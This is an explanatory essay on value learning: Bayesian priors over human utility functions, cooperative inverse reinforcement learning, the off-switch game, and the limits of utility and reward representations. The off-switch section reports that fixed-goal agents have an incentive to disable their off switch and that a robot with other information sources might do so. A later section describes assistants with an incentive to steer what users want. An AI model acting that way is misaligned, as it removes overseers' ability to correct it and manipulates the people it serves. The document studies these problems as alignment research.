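# What an agent needs in order to learn human values from a prior over utility functions

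## How is an agent that does not know the human utility function supposed to work?

Value learning is a proposed way of building artificial agents that do what people want. Designers normally give an agent a fixed goal and leave it to find the means. A value-learning agent instead starts with many candidate descriptions of what people want, assigns a probability to each, and revises those probabilities as it watches people and asks them questions. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry by joaolkf and RogerDearnaley on the forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, later developed its best-known version.

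Designers leave the agent uncertain about the human utility function because people are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and lost his food and his daughter. Even small errors can have the same effect. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of -1 per step, to reach a large but rarely available reward M. Suppose the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it is a step towards the goal. If M is large enough and the goal rare enough, the agent maximizes the mistaken reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, which gives it the worst possible true reward. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that better AI makes such errors more harmful, because a more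 capable system exploits the gap between the stated and intended goals more fully, and because people use it where more is at stake.

### From evidence to action

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or history of the world, with higher numbers for those the person wants more. Much of the technical work uses reward functions, which assign a number to each state or action. Adding these numbers up over time gives the utility of a history.

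The agent's prior is its probability distribution over utility functions before it has seen any evidence. To learn from what people do, it also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given utility function behaves. Most human models treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and make random mistakes. In Van Roy's version, a person choosing between two equally good options picks each half the time. When one option is better, the person picks it more reliably as the gap between the two widens.

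Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the human model. For each candidate utility function U,

P(U | behaviour) ∝ P(U) × P(behaviour | U).

For each possible utility function U, the agent multiplies the prior probability of U by the probability that a person with U would have behaved as this person did. It then rescales the results so that they sum to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

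Choosing an action takes one more ingredient, a world model: the agent's whole account of how things are and what follows from actions, including what people know and can do. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility under the posterior,

Σ P(U | behaviour) × E[U | a],

where the sum runs over the candidates and E[U | a] is the average utility, by the measure of U, of the outcomes that a might lead to.

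Learning about the world and learning about values are harder to separate than they look in the two formulas. Someone who walks past a kettle may not want tea, or may not have seen the kettle. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* allows for this. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of the book's chapter on value learning, the agent has a prior over possible worlds and, for each world, a prior over the correct values.

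### Tea or coffee

Suppose a robot has to bring someone a drink. It assigns probability 1/2 to the person wanting tea and 1/2 to the person wanting coffee. The right drink is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. If the robot serves tea at once, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Serving coffee at once has the same expected utility.

The robot can also ask which drink the person wants. Asking lowers utility by 0.1 because it interrupts the person, and the answer is right 80% of the time. If the answer is "tea", Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for tea and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for coffee, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. Serving tea then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Serving coffee after the answer "coffee" has the same expected utility, so asking first gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is more than 0, so the robot asks.

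A second "tea" raises the probability of tea from 0.8 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Is the second question worth its price? If it had to be the last, no: "tea" would confirm the plan, and "coffee" would put the robot back at 1/2, where tea is still as good as anything. But a robot that may go on asking can follow a contradictory answer with a third question. Continuing in the best way is then worth about 0.69, against 0.6 for serving tea after the first answer. The best plan is to ask until one drink is two answers ahead and then to stop, because a further question would cost more than it could be expected to gain. (All this treats the person's slips as independent. Someone who misheard the question the first time may well mishear it again.)

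If the robot can't ask, its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. Russell makes the more general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that an agent that can never learn more about the objective may replace all its candidate utility functions with their average and pursue that average as a fixed goal. Here the average gives both drinks 0. A value learner differs from an ordinary agent because it can expect further evidence.

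### From Dewey to *Human Compatible*

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Collecting reward is not a human goal, Dewey argued, so very capable agents of this kind would often work against people. Dewey's alternative was an agent with a pool of utility functions. For every possible future history h, meaning everything the agent will have done and observed, it has a probability for each function in the pool. The value of an action is then

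Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

with the first sum over histories and the second over utility functions. Since the weights P(U | h) depend on the whole history, the agent's plans already take account of answers it has yet to receive. Dewey claimed that such an agent could learn any initially unknown utility function, on the condition that its designers supply an account of what counts as evidence about that function. The condition is a large one.

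Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), developed in robotics and machine learning, gives a partial account of how behaviour can be evidence of what people value. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using IRL for alignment. First, a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own would have the wrong goal. If it learns from watching a person in the morning that they want coffee, it should aim to get coffee for the person, not for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as if unobserved, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it.

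Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the state of the world and a parameter θ, which picks one reward function from a set, are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior over it. At every step, both players see the state and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its posterior over θ.

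"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. If θ = 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did, on every measure used.

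In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formal version of a class of assistance games, the name now in general use. Russell built his 2019 book *Human Compatible* around the same idea, which he stated as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

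How much the agent should learn is a separate question. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines the term as learning a utility function good enough that an AI system maximising it would do better for people than they could do for themselves. A system that only imitated people well would not meet this standard.

### Why uncertainty was expected to make an agent careful

The simplest thing such an agent can do is ask. A standard result in decision theory, discussed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), is that under broad conditions a rational agent expects to do no worse if it gets information before acting, because it can always ignore what it learns. Van Roy applies this to King Midas. A genie uncertain about the king's wishes could have checked whether he really wanted his food turned to gold too. Questions do take up people's time, which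 the 0.1 in the example represents. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) has the assistant count the user's effort in evaluating a proposal when it chooses what to propose.

An uncertain agent has reason to avoid irreversible acts, because they prevent it from using what it learns later. Suppose the robot could clear a shelf by throwing out the coffee, a gain of 0.2. Only tea would be left, with an expected utility of 0, for a total of 0.2. Keeping both tins and asking is worth 0.5, so the robot keeps the coffee even though it has no idea whether anyone wants it. Russell expects that robots will generally tend to leave alone features of the world whose value they do not know, and that a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will still favour actions that widen people's options.

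An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when uncertainty about human utility removes that reason. Their robot has a plan but does not know the plan's utility to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (utility 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

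The robot that has heard "tea" once gives tea a probability of 0.8. Serving tea at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the robot instead holds up the teapot and waits, and the person stops it exactly when tea is wrong, the expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The off switch adds 0.2 because it prevents a loss of 1 in the one case in five where tea is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

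The argument depends on a link between what the person wants and when the person presses the switch. If presses came like lightning, half the time whatever the person wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.3 and the robot would do better to serve the tea at once. Real people fall somewhere between. If this person makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as going ahead, and with anyone more error-prone the robot should not wait. The authors are content with this in some cases: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the plan's utility follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from waiting is

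σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as the plan's utility rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers more as its uncertainty or the human's competence increases, and less as its best guess becomes more clear-cut.

A designer cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as correct Bayesian updating would have made it, and additional uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful. They also noted that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

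### What the example took for granted

The tea-and-coffee robot behaves well, but only because the example quietly granted it four things.

- A utility function can express what the person wants. The example gave the wish a number and assumed that the wish would hold still while the robot asked about it.
- The true utility function is in the prior. If the person wants water, a candidate with prior probability 0, then Bayes' rule multiplies 0 by something and gets 0, however many answers come in.
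- The human model is right. The 80% was a stipulation. If the person says "tea" to be polite, the robot's arithmetic is sound and its conclusion may still be wrong.
- The evidence can tell the candidates apart. If people who want tea and people who want coffee are equally likely to reply "whatever is easiest", that reply leaves the robot at 1/2 for good.

Russell reports a proof that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people, but the proof depends on assumptions about which reward functions the prior includes and how the prior is biased.

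So value learning shifts the difficulty of stating human wishes more than it removes it. The designer no longer has to write down the right utility function, but needs a prior that contains it, a model of humans that gives the right interpretation of their behaviour, and enough computation to update and plan. In the comments below the essay on ambitious value learning, Shah grants that an AI system meant to do better than people must have a good model of their mistakes, and that a wrong assumption in that model would lead it to the wrong utility function. The essay itself sets computation aside by assuming as much data and computing power as one could want.

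In practice, computation is a serious obstacle. Planning for two cooperating agents with different information is, in general, among the hardest problems in computer science. CIRL is easier because the human knows only one thing that the robot does not, θ, and this allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to turn it into a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state. The number of possible actions in the new problem still grew exponentially with the number of candidate reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the computation and solved larger games, though these were still small compared with any realistic space of human preferences.

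Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have since found the first learning algorithms for repeated assistance games that provably run in reasonable time. Even with only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies to choose from. Over many rounds, their algorithms receive at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best pair would have received, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. Their assistant even has an advantage over the tea-and-coffee robot, because it sees the reward from its action after every round.

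## Can a utility function express what people want?

In the tea-and-coffee example, each drink had a number, +1 or −1, from the start. The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms.

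- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: adding the same chance of some third outcome C to both A and B does not change which of the two the person prefers.

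If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function U such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected U is higher. We can work out the values of U from the person's choices between gambles. Suppose the person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can set U(tea) = 1 and U(water) = 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. If p is 0.7, then U(coffee) = 0.7.

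The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying U by any positive number, or adding a constant to it, gives a function that represents the same preferences. We therefore can't use the numbers to compare how much two people want tea, which is a problem when an agent learns from more than one person.

### Gaps, circles and gambles

People seem to break at least three of the axioms, including completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but an extra $100 is unlikely to settle whether to emigrate. The paper calls this a preferential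 gap and cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. A utility function cannot represent such a gap, because if staying and leaving had equal utility, the extra $100 would decide the matter.

Transitivity can fail when people weigh several considerations. Suppose someone compares three flats on rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on more of these. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on commute. The person then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

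The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known violation of independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, because with U(nothing) = 0, the first implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

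The continuity axiom is less of a problem. Someone may say that no sum of money is worth any risk of death, yet accept a small risk by crossing a busy road to save money on coffee.

### Which of these are mistakes?

A value learner should not copy a mistake that the person would want to correct. The flat hunter's circle looks like one. Starting with A, they would pay $10 to swap it for C, another $10 to swap C for B, and another to get A back, and would be $30 poorer in the same flat. Most people who saw this coming would change one of the three choices. (Which one is less obvious, and the choices themselves do not say.)

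Allais choices are harder to classify. The statistician Leonard Savage made them when Allais put the question to him, even though his own theory forbids them, and changed one of his answers after thinking it over. Other people stand by theirs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that violating independence need not lead to a certain loss. In the standard story, someone pays to throw a switch and then pays to throw it back, which is a sure loss only if the stated probabilities are correct. The commenter compares this to the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in the 1990s, which were safe only as long as its statistical model was right. Another commenter replies that the argument requires only some source of chance whose odds everyone accepts, such as a well-tested coin. That reply works for casinos and most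 experiments, but it leaves open how many choices in life have such agreed odds.

The argument that gaps are mistakes is weaker. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended completeness with a story much like the flat hunter's. Someone with no preference between staying and emigrating swaps staying for emigrating, then swaps emigrating for staying with $100 less. Neither swap went against a preference, yet the person has lost $100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that this loss cannot happen to someone who never accepts an option worse than one they have already turned down. Sami Petersen turned this into a general rule for choosing and showed that people who follow it avoid such losses. The rule requires little more than a memory of past offers, so the person can keep the gap in their preferences without losing the money.

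Other failures fall between the two kinds. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination among the habits that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise. Random errors would not make someone put off the same task every day. An agent that treats consistent choices as strong preferences will conclude that the person doesn't want the task done.

### A circle in front of a value learner

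In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out how circular choices affect a CIRL agent. In their example, a person offered two options at a time picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three, the person picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The agent considers two reward functions equally likely. One gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 10 and 5, and the other gives them 0, 5 and 10. Showing the person all three options carries a penalty of 1.

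A CIRL agent assumes that the person plays their part in the game perfectly. It therefore expects the person to take whichever of B and C is worth 10, so it expects 10 from showing only those two and 10 − 1 = 9 from showing all three. It shows B and C, the person takes B, and the agent becomes confident in the first reward function. Both candidates were wrong, since no ranking of the three options matches the person's circular preferences. Offering A and B would expose the problem, because the person would take the supposedly worthless A, but the agent has no reason to offer that pair.

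Allowing for noise in people's choices doesn't help. Suppose the agent assumes that people choose an option worth 5 more than another with odds of 9 to 1. Each choice of B over C then multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward function by 9, so after six such choices the odds are 9⁶, or about 530,000, to 1. If the agent had shown all three options six times, the person would typically have chosen A once, B twice and C three times. The choice of A is equally likely under both functions, and two choices of C cancel the two choices of B, so the third choice of C leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the second function. The agent's conclusion therefore depends on which options it shows, and it chose those options to avoid a penalty of 1.

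Ideally it would have stayed unsure and looked for other evidence of what the person cares about. But it could only divide its probability between two rankings. (The agent could even have known in advance exactly how the person would choose, a feature that the researchers' two companion examples, about a puzzle and about manipulation, also exploit.)

### Every behaviour maximises something

One defence of utility functions is that they can represent any behaviour. Suppose U is defined over whole histories and assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other. Then whatever the person did maximises U. This works even for the flat hunter's circular choices, because choosing A when B was on offer is a different history from choosing A when C was on offer.

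Some utility function fits any sequence of choices, but that fact is of little use to an agent that has to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person values an apple more than an orange. Another is a function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. The second explanation fits perfectly but implies nothing about what to buy next.

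A Bayesian agent has some protection against such functions. There are 2¹², or 4,096, possible sequences of twelve purchases, and each has its own function built to fit it. Suppose the prior spreads probability evenly over this family of functions, and gives the family as a whole the same probability as the hypothesis that the person picks apples nine times in ten. The family then gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The apple hypothesis gives it 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1², or about 0.0035, which makes the hypothesis about 14 times as likely as the family. The apple hypothesis is useful because it makes a prediction that could have failed, whereas the family gives every sequence the same probability.

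A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three rules for excluding useless functions and rejects them all. A rule can't require simple functions, because human values are complicated. It can't require functions of only the present state of the world, because people also care about the past. It can't require functions that people understand, because an agent could pursue something as foreign as the extrapolated values of an octopus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many utility functions are too hard to maximise, or even to compute, which makes them less plausible as accounts of what people want. A designer who allows every function of history can represent anyone's behaviour, but then has to rely on the prior to determine which functions carry over to new situations.

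### Rewards added up step by step

Reward functions leave less of this freedom. The standard kind is a Markov reward function, in which the reward for each step depends only on the current state and action. The reward hypothesis, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, is that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total reward from some Markov reward function.

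Suppose a person wants one tea and one coffee a day, in either order. The morning drink gives them reward r₁ and the afternoon drink gives them reward r₂. The two good days are worth r₁(tea) + r₂(coffee) and r₁(coffee) + r₂(tea). The two bad days are worth r₁(tea) + r₂(tea) and r₁(coffee) + r₂(coffee). Each pair of days contains the same four rewards, so the two pairs have the same total. If both good days are worth as much as any day can be, both bad days must be worth just as much.

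In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks of several kinds that no Markov reward function can express, including one with this structure. Another example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward function for a task in a given environment or proves that none exists. To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

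Another theorem is more troubling for value learning. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. An agent that learned a reward function in one house could not assume it would be right in the next.

Michael Bowling and colleagues later found exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) states the result, the preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Here γ is a discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If t is a first step and A and B are two possible futures after it, the fifth axiom amounts to

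U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ × (U(A) − U(B)).

The first step can shrink the difference between the two futures, but it can't change which is better. This doesn't hold for the person who wants one of each drink, who prefers coffee in the afternoon after having tea in the morning, and tea after having coffee.

The remedy is to put more into the state. If the afternoon state records what the person drank in the morning, an ordinary reward function can express the wish for variety. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any score for a whole history can be split into rewards for single steps if each state includes the history so far. The reward for each step is the score so far minus the score one step earlier. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history. Two drinks a day for thirty days, with two choices each time,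 make 2⁶⁰ possible histories, about 10¹⁸, and an agent can observe a person's choices after only a tiny fraction of them. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. Designers can limit the growth by recording only the parts of history that matter, if they know which those are. A state only needs to record a promise to reward keeping it, but almost anything in a person's past could affect whether their life makes sense as a story, another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples.

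### Several aims, and risk

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a limit on combining several objectives, each with its own reward function. A single reward function can rank all behaviours correctly only if it is a weighted sum of the separate ones. It can therefore almost never express strict priorities, minimum standards or concern for the worst-off objective, which are aims designers often have.

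A household robot looks after two people and should make the worse-off of them as well off as possible. One plan gives them 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives each of them 4. The robot should choose the third. If its utility function is a weighted sum with positive weights v and w, the third plan is worth 4v + 4w, while the other two are worth 10v and 10w. Those two average 5v + 5w, so at least one of them scores higher than the third plan whatever the weights are.

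Risk raises a similar difficulty. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. A utility function can represent this preference by making the second million worth less than the first. This is harder with rewards that add up over time. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by a constant and a positive factor. So no other reward function can keep the same ranking and make further gains count for less. Whether a gamble is worth taking may also depend on how much the person already has, and a Markov reward can't take that into account unless the state records it.

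They also considered instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a reward function can express this by penalising every state from which the agent can't return. But different environments have different dead ends, and no single reward function covers them all. The robot kept the coffee tin because it might learn something later, but a person may want options kept open for their own sake, which is hard to write as a reward.

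How much these results matter depends on what it means for a reward function to express a task. Skalse and Abate note that if the function only has to make one desired behaviour optimal, the problem is close to trivial, at least for behaviour that doesn't depend on history or chance. They require it to capture the whole ranking of behaviours because learning systems seldom find the best one in a complicated environment, so how it ranks the imperfect ones matters too. That is a reasonable requirement for an agent that will act on what it has learned. They leave open how much an agent loses by pursuing the nearest Markov reward instead. They point out that specialised algorithms already exist for many of these aims, whereas most methods for learning rewards from people still fit a single Markov reward.

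### Wishes that change

In CIRL, θ is fixed at the start. Suppose a person's answers are right 80% of the time, and they ask the robot for coffee on six mornings. Then a doctor advises them to give up coffee, and they ask for tea on the next four. Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so on the tenth morning the robot still favours coffee by 4² = 16 to 1, because it has treated the change of mind as four mistakes.

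A better model lets θ change. *Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes such a model by Micah Carroll and colleagues. In it, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can alter it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a related formalism that can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

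Such models describe the change but don't determine which wishes the agent should serve. A robot that tries to satisfy whatever the person will want later has a reason to talk them into liking water, which is cheap and always available. A robot that sticks to the original wishes will go on making coffee against the doctor's advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same incentive to influence what people want in assistants whose reward depends on the user's current request. If such an assistant adds up reward across requests, it gains by steering the user towards requests that are easy to fulfil. Each policy corresponds to some utility function over histories, so a utility function can express which wishes to serve, but the agent can't learn this by watching the person drink coffee and then tea.

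### Many people, one utility function

Systems that learn from human judgements usually pool them from many people. These judgements can depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024) that standard methods of learning from comparisons, when they ignore hidden context, in effect combine the judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

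This can produce odd results. Suppose six people rank three options A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. Between A and B, 60% choose A, so a system trained on that comparison alone puts A first. If the training data also includes comparisons with C, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%. The system then puts B first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best. As with the circular choices, the learned ranking depends on which options people saw.

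The answers to "A or B?" also don't show how strongly people feel. They would be the same even if the six preferred A only slightly and the four would suffer badly from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the system learn a range of possible scores for each option instead of just one, so that a wide range signals disagreement. In their experiments with chatbots, this revealed conflicting aims among the people who had supplied the data and made the chatbots harder to trick into harmful answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) belongs to a related line of work that keeps objectives separate.

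Jury learning, which Shen and colleagues describe in their tutorial, lets the user choose who sits on a simulated jury and predicts each member's vote separately. In a test on whether online comments were toxic, the juries people chose changed 14% of a standard classifier's decisions. Changes were most likely on divisive subjects such as racism and mental illness, and rare for comments about weddings and hugs. Someone still has to choose the jury. Someone also has to choose the weights if the agent adds up everyone's utilities, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives each person's utilities an arbitrary scale.

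### Should the target be a utility function at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think general-purpose AI should not rely on a utility function to represent what people want. Part of their argument is that people work out their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which both describe and judge a thing. A utility function records the preferences but not the reasons, and without the reasons an agent can't tell how the preferences would extend to an unfamiliar case. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides, even if some options are still incomparable.

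Their other worry is that an agent that maximises a utility function has to fill any gaps in people's preferences, and may then steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed a preference. As an alternative, they describe assistants that have complete preferences within each task but none between one series of tasks and another, which would remove the incentive to steer the user's requests. They concede that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale. For AI that serves many people, they would replace preferences with standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. They accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and that uncertainty about the utility function may make even a fully coherent agent safe.

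The best defence of utility functions is that they represent an ideal. In the comments on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter grants that people do not maximise utility but argues that utility theory is about what they could coherently value after reflection. Nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so an agent may lose little by approximating them with consistent ones. Where someone is torn, an agent could treat them as several people and combine their utilities. The commenter sees no similar reason to build in prospect theory, a psychological model that predicts risky choices better than expected utility does, because an agent need not adopt people's inconsistencies just because a model describes them well.

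Another commenter objects that the approximation could go badly wrong. This commenter loves their children and likes chocolate, but is annoyed with their children far more often than they are tired of chocolate. An agent that treats consistent choices as strong preferences would rank chocolate above the children. A third participant asks in what sense an AI would be misaligned if it copied a person's circular preferences exactly.

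The defence is convincing for circular preferences, which people generally want to get rid of. It is less convincing for the emigrant, who might reflect for years, make no error, and still have no ranking to report. The defence also changes what the agent has to learn. The true utility function becomes the one a person would settle on after reflection, if there is one, and it may be defined in terms that neither the person nor the agent uses yet. Nobody has written that function down, but the agent can find it only if the designer has included it in the prior.

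## Why must the true utility function have positive prior probability?

Bayes' rule moves probability around among the candidates in the prior, but it cannot add a new candidate. With the rescaling step written out, the rule for a utility function U and data D is

P(U | D) = P(U) × P(D | U) / P(D),

where P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the candidates. If P(U) = 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever D is. Each posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence, so U stays at 0 for good.

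In the earlier example, a person wants water, and the robot gives tea and coffee a probability of 1/2 each. If the human model allows tea drinkers and coffee drinkers to say "water" by mistake one time in twenty, the robot treats a request for water as a slip. Both candidates explain the slip equally well, so the probabilities stay at 1/2, even after a hundred more requests for water. If the human model rules out such slips, P(D) is 0, and the robot would have to divide 0 by 0 to update. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) draws the usual conclusion that any possible hypothesis needs a prior above zero, however unlikely it is.

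### When there are too many functions to go round

In a continuous space, no prior can follow that advice exactly. In the example with paperclips and staples, the value θ of a paperclip could be any number from 0 to 1. A uniform prior gives the range from 0.48 to 0.50 a probability of 0.02, but gives 0.49, like every other single value, a probability of 0.

This is usually harmless. Data can push nearly all the probability into a narrow range around 0.49, and a robot that settled on 0.48 would still make 50 of each item. The prior must, however, give positive probability to every range around the true value, however narrow. A prior spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 fails this requirement because it gives no probability to the values just around 0.49.

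Rules without exceptions are harder to learn. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, works through the example of the black ravens, which also applies to a person who never wants meat. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over the fraction of meals that the person wants without meat, and then sees 100 meatless meals, it assigns probability 0.994 to the fraction being at least 95%. But it still assigns probability 0 to the fraction being exactly 100%, and it gives the next 100 meals only a 101/201 chance, about one half, of all being meatless.

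Hutter proposes giving the special value positive prior probability. If "never" starts with probability 1/2 and the other half is spread evenly over the other values, 100 meatless meals raise the probability of "never" to 101/102. But the designer has to know which values need positive probability, and "never on Fridays" needs its own.

### What Doob and Schwartz proved

A posterior is consistent if it concentrates ever more closely around the truth as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem in 1949. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn from the agent's prior, observations are drawn independently from the distribution that hypothesis predicts, and different hypotheses predict different distributions. Then, under some technical conditions, the posterior converges to the truth with probability 1.

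Doob's theorem guarantees consistency only according to the agent's own prior. The posterior is consistent for every truth outside some set to which the prior gives probability 0, but that set may contain the actual truth. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, reports the standard criticism that a prior with all its weight on one point satisfies the theorem, even though its posterior is inconsistent if the truth is any other point. The robot that considers only tea and coffee also satisfies the theorem. According to its prior, it is certain to find out what the person wants, even if the person wants water.

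Miller thinks the criticism is partly misplaced, because a well-chosen prior shrinks the set of exceptions. If a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero total volume, although nobody can say whether a given truth is one of them. A utility function over all histories may well need infinitely many numbers, and then the set of exceptions can be large. In *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, Kleijn (2016) recounts David Freedman's result that the posterior is not consistent for most pairs of a truth and a prior, in the topological sense of "most".

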